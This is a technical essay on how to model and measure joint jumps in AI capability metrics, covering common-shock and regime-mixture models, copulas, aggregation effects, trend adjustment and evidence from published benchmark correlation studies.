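With four metrics there are 15 possible kinds of shock, one for each set of metrics a shock might hit. With ten metrics there are 1,023. The rates of these shocks can't be determined just from how often each pair of metrics jumps together. Suppose each metric jumps at 5% of releases and each pair jumps together at 1%. One explanation is a shock that hits all four metrics at 1% of releases. Another is six different shocks, each hitting one pair at 1% of releases, and then all four metrics almost never jump together.

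A shock need not affect every component it reaches. Lindskog and McNeil (2003), in *Common Poisson Shock Models*, illustrate this with windstorms that cause insurance losses in France and Germany.

| Type of storm | Storms a year | Chance of a French loss | Chance of a German loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| West European | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Central European | 3 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Pan-European | 3 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

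France has an average of five losses a year and Germany has six. If losses in the two countries are independent given the type of storm, an average of three storms a year cause losses in both. If the losses are as strongly dependent as the table allows, the average is four. The expected total over five years is 55 losses in either case, but the variance is 85 in the first case and 95 in the second. With no common storms, the variance would be 55.

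An analyst who models a new training method as a common shock must also choose how closely to link its effects on different metrics. If the method has an 80% chance of producing a jump in each of four metrics, the chance that it produces all four is 41% when the outcomes are independent and 80% when they are linked as closely as possible. Lindskog and McNeil report that in credit risk, assumptions about dependence often affect the tail of the losses much more than the accuracy of each borrower's default probability does.

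### Releases from a different regime

A regime is a state with its own data distribution. Occasional switches between regimes can produce frequent joint jumps in metrics that usually look unrelated.

In a hypothetical example, four metrics have independent, standard normal residuals at 95% of releases. At the other 5%, perhaps those that introduce a new training method, all four residuals shift up by three standard deviations but remain independent apart from that shift.

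Among ordinary releases, the correlation between any two metrics is zero. In the full record, the shift adds a shared variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 3², or about 0.43, to all the metrics. Each metric also has its own variance of 1, so the correlation is 0.43/1.43, or 0.30.

Now count a residual above 2.5 as a jump. A given metric jumps at 0.62% of ordinary releases and 69.1% of shifted ones. The chance that all four jump is

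0.95 × 0.0062⁴ + 0.05 × 0.691⁴ = 0.0114

or about 1.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. The next table compares this with the estimates of analysts who don't know about the shift.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance that all four exceed 2.5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary releases only | 1.5 in a billion |
| Correct marginal distributions, assuming independence | 1 in 370,000 |
| Correct marginal distributions and a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.30 | 1 in 2,900 |
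| The actual mixture | 1 in 87 |

An analyst using a Gaussian copula would underestimate the joint probability by a factor of more than 30, even if they knew every marginal distribution and the full-record correlation exactly, because the copula spreads the correlation over all releases when it comes entirely from 5% of them.

The mixture is also a linear factor model whose factor takes only the values 0 and 3. For jumps above 2.5, it nearly matches a common shock that occurs at 5% of releases and has a 69% chance of making each metric jump.

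Yet the tail dependence coefficient λ is zero. Given that one metric exceeds a threshold, the probability that a second does too is 43% at 1.5, 59% at 2.5, 16% at 4 and 2% at 5. It falls at high thresholds because a residual far above 3 requires a large random deviation on top of the shift, and these deviations are independent across metrics.

Manner and Segers (2009), in *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas*, found a similar effect when the correlation varies at random. A mixture of Gaussian copulas still has a λ of zero, but joint extremes are much more common at practical thresholds than under a single Gaussian copula with the same overall correlation. They call this near asymptotic dependence.

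A short record can easily contain no shifted releases. Epoch AI's record-setting series has 13 releases. If shifts occur independently at 5% of releases, the probability that a series of that length includes none is 0.95¹³, or 51%. An analyst with such a record would see no sign of a second regime. Regimes can also last, as the shift to reasoning models may have done, and a trend line fitted afterwards could absorb much of the jump.

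Malevergne and Sornette point out that when a regime is identified after the fact, an apparent change in correlation may reflect a real change in the process or only the analyst's selection of large movements. In *Testing for asymmetric dependency structures in financial markets*, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) fitted American and British stock returns with a model that switches between two unobserved regimes, then tested whether dependence was the same in both. They rejected equal dependence, and the regime associated with market downturns showed signs of lower-tail dependence. The record of AI releases may contain only one or two examples of a regime, so outside evidence that a developer had introduced a new method would help to identify it.

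### Adding metrics together

Weak correlations between individual variables can produce strong correlations between their totals. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, studied American flood insurance claims, adjusted for income growth in each county. The correlation averaged 0.04 between two randomly chosen counties, 0.23 between the totals for two separate groups of 100 counties, and 0.71 between the totals for two separate groups of 500. Kousky and Cooke warn that such small correlations can undermine an insurer's usual strategy of holding many policies to stabilise its losses.

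If every variable has the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the correlation between the totals of two separate groups of N variables is

Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Each variable's own noise partly cancels out in the total, while the shared part adds up. For ρ = 0.04 and N = 100, the formula gives 0.81. The flood figure of 0.23 is much lower, probably because a few counties with very large claims dominate the totals, so less of the noise cancels.

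Tail dependence can grow in the same way. In one of their models, the variables are exponential and share a random rate. When two individual variables have a correlation of 0.10, the λ between them is 0.001, but the λ between two sums of 50 variables is 0.34. When the correlation is 0.33, λ rises from 0.125 to 0.77.

Another of their models shows that this need not happen. Two groups of events depend on the same unobserved variable, and each event has a 10% chance of occurring. The table shows the chance that more than 70% of the events in one group occur, given that more than 70% in the other do. The rank correlation between the unobserved variable and the quantity that triggers each event is 0.5 in every case.

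| Copula linking each event to the shared cause | 10 events in each group | 100 events in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 60% | 84% |
| Gaussian | 26% | 90% |
| Frank | 14% | 0.1% |

The Gaussian result is surprising because the Gaussian copula has a λ of zero. Under this copula, nearly every event in both groups occurs when the shared cause is large enough. Under the Frank copula, even the highest possible value of the shared cause gives each event only a 55% chance of occurring. More than 70% of a group's events can then occur only by luck, which becomes less likely as the group grows and doesn't make the same outcome more likely in the other group. The marginal distributions also affect amplification. Cooke and colleagues found much weaker amplification in simulated sums of 120 Pareto variables, with tails so heavy that the mean is infinite, than in sums of 40 normal variables.

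Composite indices of AI capability average many benchmarks, so they may jump together much more often than single benchmarks do. In the regime example, suppose each of the four metrics is replaced with an index that averages ten separate metrics of the same kind. The chance that a given one exceeds 2.5 rises only from 4.0% to 4.7%, but the chance that the other three also exceed 2.5, given that one does, rises from 28% to 84%.

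An analyst therefore can't apply a λ estimated from individual benchmarks to composite indices, or the reverse. Averaging also hides narrow advances. A jump of five standard deviations on one of ten standardized benchmarks raises their average by only half a benchmark standard deviation. Two indices may therefore rarely jump separately even if their underlying benchmarks often jump alone.

### What the analyst has to know

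Each of these models replaces the choice of copula with assumptions about a cause.

| Model | What the analyst must know | Joint jumps at higher thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear factor | Each metric's loading, and the tails of the factor and the noise | Persist if the factor's tail is heavy enough, and fade if all parts are normal |
| Common shock | How often shocks hit each set of metrics | Depend on the size of the shocks, which the basic model leaves out |
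| Regime mixture | How often the regime changes, how far each metric shifts, and any remaining dependence within each regime | Fade once the threshold is well above the shift |

The factor model makes the most use of ordinary releases, since the loadings can be estimated from them. But they provide little information about the tail exponent, and a benchmark score can't follow a power law near 100%.

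Common-shock rates have to be estimated from a record that includes shocks or set by judgement. Lindskog and McNeil assume that the rates for their storms come from a mixture of data and expert opinion. Meyers, who models insurance losses from different lines of business, pools data from several insurers to estimate how large the common shocks are. Pooling data from several AI developers might help in the same way, but a method that spreads quickly from one company to the rest is a single shock, however many companies' releases it affects.

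In the regime example, the chance of a joint jump is nearly proportional to the frequency of shifted releases. If they make up 1% of releases instead of 5%, the chance falls from 1.1% to 0.23%. The size of the shift matters more. With shifts still at 5% of releases, a shift of two standard deviations in the metrics gives a joint jump at 1 release in 2,200, while a shift of four gives 1 in 26. If an analyst knows only that the frequency is between 1% and 5% and the shift is between two and four standard deviations, the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 26.

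## Turning technology and AI records into usable data

Copulas, extreme value models and shared-cause models start from residuals, but the raw records are lists of prices and test scores. To get residuals, an analyst has to choose a scale, a unit of observation and a trend. Each choice can create spurious joint jumps or hide real ones.

### Technology costs as a random walk

Research on older technologies offers the most thoroughly tested model. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their model uses the logarithm of cost, so a 10% fall counts the same for a cheap product as for an expensive one:

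yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the log cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and nₜ is that year's noise. This model is a random walk with drift. For solar modules, μ was −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15.

The common alternative is to fit a straight line through the log costs. This treats a shock as temporary, so the next cost should return to near the line, whereas a random walk treats the shock as permanent, so later changes start from the new level. Suppose a new process permanently cuts a cost to 30% below its old path. Residuals from the old line then stay large for years and look like a run of jumps, while the yearly changes contain a single large residual. Yearly changes therefore suit permanent advances better, but they handle measurement errors worse, because one price recorded too low produces a large fall and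 then an equally large rise.

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk by forecasting the past. At each year in each series, they estimated the drift and the standard deviation of the noise, K, from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast up to 20 years ahead. Many series had only 15 or 20 points, too few to test alone, so they pooled all 6,391 forecast errors. They first divided each error by the estimated K, because the costs of fast-improving technologies also fluctuate more. With m past changes and a forecast τ years ahead, the average squared error in these units should be

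(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulation of new shocks, and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated drift. The fraction at the front allows for error in K. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for one ten years ahead.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond closed most of the gap by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

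yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

A θ of 0.63 fitted the errors best. At that value, a shock that lowers log cost by 0.10 lowers it by another 0.063 a year later, so an analyst who doesn't subtract the carry-over may count one breakthrough as two jumps. The value of θ is uncertain, though, because estimates from individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, and using yearly average prices can produce some carry-over by itself.

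Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in the shocks. But dividing by a standard deviation K estimated from only five changes makes the tails heavy, because the estimate is sometimes far too low. The rescaled errors should follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 3 about 2% of the time. A normal variable exceeds 3 only about 0.1% of the time, so a threshold of 3 based on the normal distribution would flag roughly 15 times as many jumps as intended.

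### Experience curves and the missing correlations

An experience curve relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. In its usual form, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, wrote this in terms of yearly changes:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + ηₜ

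where xₜ is the logarithm of cumulative production and ηₜ is noise. For solar modules, ω was −0.38, which means that cost fell by 23% with each doubling.

Even when given the true future production, this model forecast 51 technologies only slightly better than a model based on time alone. Cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that it is nearly a proxy for time. For solar modules, its logarithm rose by 0.32 a year. Multiplying that by the model's coefficient of −0.38 gives −0.12 a year, almost exactly the drift that the time-based model finds in the same data.

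The choice matters more for jumps, because the residual ηₜ excludes whatever production growth explains. If a construction boom cut the costs of two technologies at once, both would have large residuals from a time trend but perhaps ordinary ones from an experience curve. An analyst who fitted AI scores against training compute would likewise remove jumps that came from unusually large training runs. To estimate how often metrics jump together for any reason, an analyst should fit the trend against time.

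None of this work estimates the strength of correlations between technologies. Farmer and Lafond's pooled errors show how far a typical technology deviates from its forecast, but not whether several deviate in the same year. When they calculate the chance that solar modules become cheaper than a rival, they assume that the two costs are independent. Lafond and colleagues drop overly similar technologies to minimise correlations between the series. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) studies how to divide investment between two technologies and generally assumes that they are uncorrelated.

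These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but they are not evidence that technologies jump separately. An analyst could check whether they do by lining up the residuals by year, but much of the data is on chemicals and comes from a single book published in 1972, so the result would mostly describe one industry in one period.

### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, whereas a cost can keep falling by 10% a year. Equal gains in points are therefore not equally hard to achieve. The usual remedy is to convert the score, written as a fraction p, to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.

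| Change in score | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 95% to 99% | 4 | 1.65 |

The largest gain in points can be the smallest in logits, so the logit transformation can change which releases count as jumps. Before taking logits, the analyst should rescale any score whose real limits are not 0 and 100%. Guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options per question, so a score of 40% is a fifth of the way from the floor to the ceiling. Mistakes in the answer key can also put the highest achievable score below 100%.

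The logit transform magnifies chance differences between scores near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.04 logits to a score of 50% but 0.70 to a score of 98%. Epoch AI deals with this in its indices for separate fields by requiring a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the field's benchmarks.

The logit is also only one of several plausible scales. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the curve an analyst assumes between capability and score largely determines the size of each gain. Ho and colleagues compared an S-shaped curve, which matches the logit, with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. They explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, respectively, so the data barely distinguish them. On the logit scale, a rise from 85% to 95% is three times as large as a rise from 50% to 60%, but on the straight line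 the two rises are equal. If a joint jump appears on only one of these scales, the evidence for it is weak.

No transformation can recover a jump on a saturated benchmark, where the best models already score close to the maximum. Suppose a new training method adds one logit to every score. A model that would have scored 50% on one benchmark now scores 73%, an obvious jump. On a benchmark where it would have scored 97%, it now scores 98.9%, or about two more correct answers out of 100, which could easily be luck. Because the second jump is so hard to detect, counts from saturated benchmarks make joint jumps look rarer than they are. Very hard benchmarks cause the same problem when scores are near zero.

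Dropping these benchmarks leaves short records. According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Four benchmarks from different years may therefore never all be informative at the same time.

### How the ECI joins short records

The ECI gets around short lives by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. In the version that Ho and colleagues published in 2025, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

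score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns logits back into a score between 0 and 1. If D is 2 and α is 3, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 2.5 should score 82%.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted every C, D and α together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same number to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed one benchmark's difficulty at zero. They also fixed its α at 1, since the units of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI's current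 scale instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version that uses Bayesian modelling, which builds uncertainty into the results.

The ECI can show that a release is far above trend, but not whether the jump was broad or narrow, because each model has only one C. Suppose a model scores near 50% on each of four benchmarks with an α of 1. If the next model gains 2 logits on one benchmark and nothing on the others, its C rises by roughly 0.5. A model that gains 0.5 logits on all four gets about the same C. If an analyst used C to reconstruct the four scores, they would always rise together, because the formula calculates all of them from the same C.

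The differences between actual and predicted scores contain information about separate abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. But these differences can't measure joint jumps either, because C already includes the shared part of each gain. In the simplest case, four metrics are independent and equally variable, and C is their average. After C is subtracted, any two of the metrics have a correlation of −1/3, so independent metrics would appear to move in opposite directions.

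Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales the mathematics and software indices to the same level as the general index, so they can't show whether the two fields improve at the same rate. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single general index with several numbers. Four of its ten fitting runs settled on a second solution that placed human performance slightly differently, which moved some forecast dates for AI overtaking human experts by months or years.

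A test of joint jumps therefore has to use separate benchmarks, each with its own trend. The ECI can be one of the metrics if none of the others is used to compute it.

### What counts as one observation

The simplest unit is the release, but developers often offer one model in several versions, such as a smaller one or one that reasons for longer. These versions share most of their training, so a new method can improve all of them at once. Suppose a record contains 20 models in five versions each, and residuals from versions of the same model have a correlation of 0.8. The 100 rows then provide as much information about an average as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 24, independent releases. Worse, a single joint jump could appear in the record five times.

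It is safer to keep one version of each model, chosen by a rule set before looking at the results. Ho and colleagues took the highest score when a model had results from several test settings. That rule is simple, but it favours models that were tested more often. It can also combine a mathematics score from one setting with a coding score from another, even if the model did not achieve both in any single setting.

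Calendar months give evenly spaced data. The analyst records the best score so far on each metric at the end of each month, then calculates the monthly gains. However, every metric has a gain of zero in months without a major release. Suppose that releases come in half of all months and that each metric then gains 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point that is independent across metrics. The monthly gains have a correlation of 0.67, entirely because the metrics share a release schedule.

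Another option is to use only record-setting models, as in Epoch AI's trend data. This removes small, cheap models that were never meant to lead, but it makes the results depend on how developers divide their progress into releases. Lewis imagines a company that has a far better model and can release it at once or as 100 small upgrades. Only the single release produces an enormous jump in the data, although capability ends up at the same level either way.

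Uneven gaps between releases can also create false joint jumps. After nine months, an ordinary release will be well ahead of the last one on every metric at once. If each metric follows a random walk, the analyst can correct for a gap of g months with

residual = (change − μ × g) / (K × √g)

where μ and K are now monthly. A nine-month gap has nine times the expected gain of a one-month gap and three times the typical noise.

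Staggered release dates can also hide joint jumps. If one developer uses a new method in a coding model and another uses it in a mathematics model a month later, no single release jumps on both metrics. Quarterly data would usually put both jumps in the same period, but if the timing is random, the two dates fall in different quarters a third of the time. A three-month window that moves forward one month at a time would capture every such pair, but the windows overlap, so they aren't independent.

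### Shared trends and misplaced breaks

Any two metrics that rise over time will be highly correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated. In this invented example, metric A gains 2 points per release and metric B gains 3, and each value is one point above or below its metric's trend.

| Release | A | Residual of A | B | Residual of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | +1 | 14 | +1 |
| 2 | 23 | −1 | 15 | −1 |
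| 3 | 25 | −1 | 18 | −1 |
| 4 | 29 | +1 | 23 | +1 |
| 5 | 31 | +1 | 24 | −1 |
| 6 | 31 | −1 | 29 | +1 |
| 7 | 33 | −1 | 32 | +1 |
| 8 | 37 | +1 | 33 | −1 |

The correlation is 0.97 between the scores and exactly zero between the residuals. The trend also creates apparent tail dependence. Releases 7 and 8 have the two highest scores on both metrics, so an analyst who counted shared extremes in the raw scores would conclude that extremes on the two metrics always coincide.

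Date adjustment removes this effect. The analyst regresses each metric's scores, after any logit transformation, on the models' release dates and keeps the residuals. Reported correlations between AI benchmarks depend heavily on whether researchers made this adjustment.

Subtracting a straight-line trend may not be enough if shocks are permanent. Two unrelated random walks can each spend years above or below their fitted lines, and these long spells often overlap by chance. Lafond and colleagues had a similar problem when they regressed log cost directly on log cumulative production. The results for about half of their technologies showed a standard warning sign of a spurious relationship, which is one reason they used yearly changes.

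The trend's slope can also change, and the analyst then has to date the break. Suppose a metric starts at zero and rises one point a month for a year, then two points a month. At month 24, a release scores 7 points above this path. Three analysts know the correct slopes but place the break at different dates, and each counts a residual above 5 points as a jump.

| Month | Score | Residual, break at month 12 (correct) | Residual, break at month 18 | Residual, break at month 6 |
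|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 18 | 24 | 0 | +6 | −6 |
| 24 | 43 | +7 | +13 | +1 |

An analyst who dates the break correctly finds one jump. Dating it six months late creates a second jump at month 18, and dating it six months early erases the real one. Applying the same wrong date to four metrics would create or erase jumps in all of them at once, which is the pattern of a joint jump.

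AI metrics give conflicting dates for the break in trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at April 2024 in the ECI and October 2024 in the evaluator METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before its break and 15 points a year afterwards. Using October instead of April for the ECI would therefore raise every later residual by about 3.5 points, or roughly three months of progress at the faster pace.

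Lewis suggests that changes in the tests could explain part of this acceleration. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared that year. The newer benchmarks also separate models of similar ability more sharply, with an average α about 1.5 times that of older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive because it is also consistent with a real acceleration. If the explanation is right, a change in the tests could look like a common shock to every metric that relies on them.

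Fitting a trend with a break can remove the jump an analyst wants to study, even if the break is dated correctly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several trend curves on four metrics. On the three that showed strong evidence of acceleration, two separate straight lines predicted held-out data best. Lines fitted separately don't have to meet, so the gap between them would absorb any step that the first reasoning models caused. To count the arrival of those models as a possible joint jump, an analyst would have to fit the trend only to earlier models and measure the first reasoning models against it.

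## What AI benchmark data show about metrics moving together

Most research on how AI benchmarks relate to one another tests whether models that score high on one benchmark also score high on another. The chance that scores on two benchmarks will jump together depends instead on surprises, the part of each new score that the earlier trend did not predict. Two benchmarks can give almost identical model rankings without sharing any surprises, so a high correlation between score levels is only weak evidence about joint jumps.

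### Agreement between benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated the Spearman rank correlation between score levels across models for each pair in a set of benchmarks, and found a median of 0.73. Its write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It also reports a median of 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, but its account of the method swaps the two figures. The first version is probably right, since Epoch AI concludes that agreement across categories is nearly as high as within them.

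Some of these pairs share only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance.

Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises correlations between benchmarks. METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models released so far apart in the same order. Suppose that two hypothetical metrics both rise 15 points a year, and that scores on each vary independently around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the metrics is 0.43 among models released evenly over one year and 0.92 among models released evenly over four years.

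### One strong dimension and a weak second one

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, applied it to the scores behind the ECI, again in levels. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it amounts to a measure of general capability.

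The second component was barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gives positive weight to benchmarks where a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weight to vision and the hardest mathematics. Burnham calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest are all OpenAI's. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

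Other studies of score levels also find one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the total variance.

These results are consistent with both of the worlds Burnham describes, a "deep" one with a single underlying ability and a "contingent" one where developers invest in each ability separately. AI has resembled each at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

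The two worlds predict different tails if developers change their priorities. Suppose a developer runs four separate efforts, each with an independent 50% chance of producing a jump at a major release. All four then jump at about 6% of major releases. If the developer cuts back two of the efforts and their chances fall to 5% each, the joint probability drops to about 0.06%. In the deep world, progress on any of the four would raise the others, so the same cut would matter far less. An analyst who estimated tail dependence while developers were funding all their efforts could therefore badly overstate it for a later period of specialisation.

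Burnham treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data. A better test would check whether scores follow general capability on a benchmark that measures something unusual, which developers have not trained for.

Haznitrama and colleagues' own benchmark comes close to this. It adapts three psychological tests of abstract reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Across 10 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But the picture version of the abstract reasoning test had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With so few models, the true correlation could be above 0.6, so this is only a hint that some abilities move separately.

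### What remains after date adjustment

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much of the agreement remains after adjusting for date. The scores come from the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published on 6 July 2026. Its advantage is that one organisation tested every model in the same way. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four of the 12 are "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The others cover scientific knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

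Before any adjustment, every pair of benchmarks had a positive rank correlation, and the mean was 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After adjustment for release date, the first factor's share was 59.6%.

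The fall of 14.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7. The data are therefore compatible with release date explaining a large part of the first factor's dominance, and also with it explaining none. The estimate changes with the sample and the adjustment as well:

| Sample | Adjustment | Fall in the first factor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | Date | 14.9 points |
| 89 models, one configuration each | Date | 24.1 points |
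| 58 configurations with known training compute | Date | 16.5 points |
| The same 58 | Date and compute | 9.3 points |

The last row looks odd, because adjusting for more should leave less in common. But the share is a ratio. If an adjustment halved the variation on all three factors, the benchmarks would have much less in common while the first factor's share stayed the same. For joint jumps, the correlation between residuals matters more. A rough figure follows from Zhu's results if release date affects each benchmark only through general capability and explains half of that capability's variation. A correlation of 0.79 then falls to

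(0.79 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) = 0.65

The date-adjusted correlation still partly reflects differences between flagship and cheaper models, so it does not isolate the correlation between surprises at the frontier. On any given date, developers offer a flagship model and several cheaper ones, and the cheaper ones fall below trend on nearly every benchmark. The proportion of the remaining shared variation that comes from this difference is unknown, but if it is half, removing it would lower the correlation to just under 0.5.

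Zhu also asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks don't. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Yet three factors predicted a held-out economic benchmark slightly better than a single average of the other scores, explaining 81% of the variance in the economic scores compared with 77%. This advantage held for linear prediction methods but reversed for decision-tree methods, which fitted the data worse.

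When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first grouped the economic benchmarks, the second mainly reflected academic knowledge and instruction following, and the third consisted almost entirely of a physics benchmark. Burnham's weak second component also separates long practical tasks from advanced mathematics. Neither result is firm, but together they suggest which metrics are most likely to diverge if only some of them jump.

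### What remains after removing model size

Model size is the other obvious reason for scores to agree. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 open models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Before any adjustment, the rank correlation between task groups averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 (a test of sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about liars) to 0.93 (two tests with questions about items in a list).

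Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to each group's scores against the logarithm of parameter count, then correlated the residuals. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The data seemed to support six factors instead of five. The residuals still reflect differences between models rather than surprises over time, because Kearns removed the effect of size but not of release date.

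How much of the shared variation the first factor holds depends heavily on the scale of the scores. In Kearns's data, it held 72% for raw scores. After a logit transformation that also allowed for guessing, the largest factor held only 41%, even in a version of the model without size. In Zhu's data, a logit transformation raised the share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Zhu had earlier misread Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of removing size, and used it to set a threshold of 15 points for the fall after date adjustment. Zhu discloses the mistake but kept the threshold, so it means little that the observed fall of 14.9 points just missed it.

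Even a dominant factor would not establish tail dependence, since λ is still zero if the factor and the noise are both normal.

### Agreement among the very best models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives limited evidence about the tails, though still in levels. It analyses more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. Its preferred structure has one general factor and a smaller factor for each benchmark. Some pairs of questions stayed correlated even after both were accounted for, so the benchmarks share something that these factors don't capture.

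Hardy and colleagues then compared the published leaderboard with a ranking of the models by the general factor, estimated with allowance for model size, training choices and who had submitted the model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86. Only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of the factor ranking, whereas 64% of the leaderboard's bottom 1% were also in the bottom 1% of the factor ranking. Under a Gaussian copula with the same correlation, the overlap would be about half at each end.

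Agreement between the two rankings was much weaker at the top than the overall correlation suggests, and somewhat stronger at the bottom. This is probably because weak models fail at almost everything, while many of the leaders are variants of the same few models with nearly equal scores. Both rankings use the same answers and are not separate metrics, so this result is not an estimate of λ between benchmarks. But it does mean that extending a correlation from thousands of ordinary models to the few at the frontier is risky.

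The same study found that a training method can improve one ability while weakening another. Models with a feature associated with instruction tuning did better on the factor specific to following instructions, but worse on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. A common shock might therefore raise some metrics and lower others, which would make a joint jump less likely than a simple common-shock model implies.

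### Acceleration in three metrics out of four

Evidence about movements over time is much scarcer. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. The first three had accelerated. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off rise between the two. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

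This is the nearest thing in the record to a joint jump with a known cause, but the evidence is ambiguous. On each metric alone, several smoothly accelerating curves with no one-off rise predicted new results about as well. The label "reasoning models" also covers several changes from the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. The metrics also overlap, since the mathematics index and the ECI both use FrontierMath and a mock mathematics competition.

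WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. If that explains the lack of acceleration, the rise in the other three metrics came more from developers' choices than from a general improvement, as we would expect in the contingent world. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models before the change, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

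The three metrics that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI cautions that other fields may not have sped up as much. The arrival of reasoning models may therefore count as a joint jump if the set contains only these three metrics, but it does not if the set also includes WeirdML. Either way, it is a single event, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

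### Broad and narrow gains in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is the best-documented case of a recent model above trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These figures measure deviations from the trend, which the correlations between benchmarks do not.

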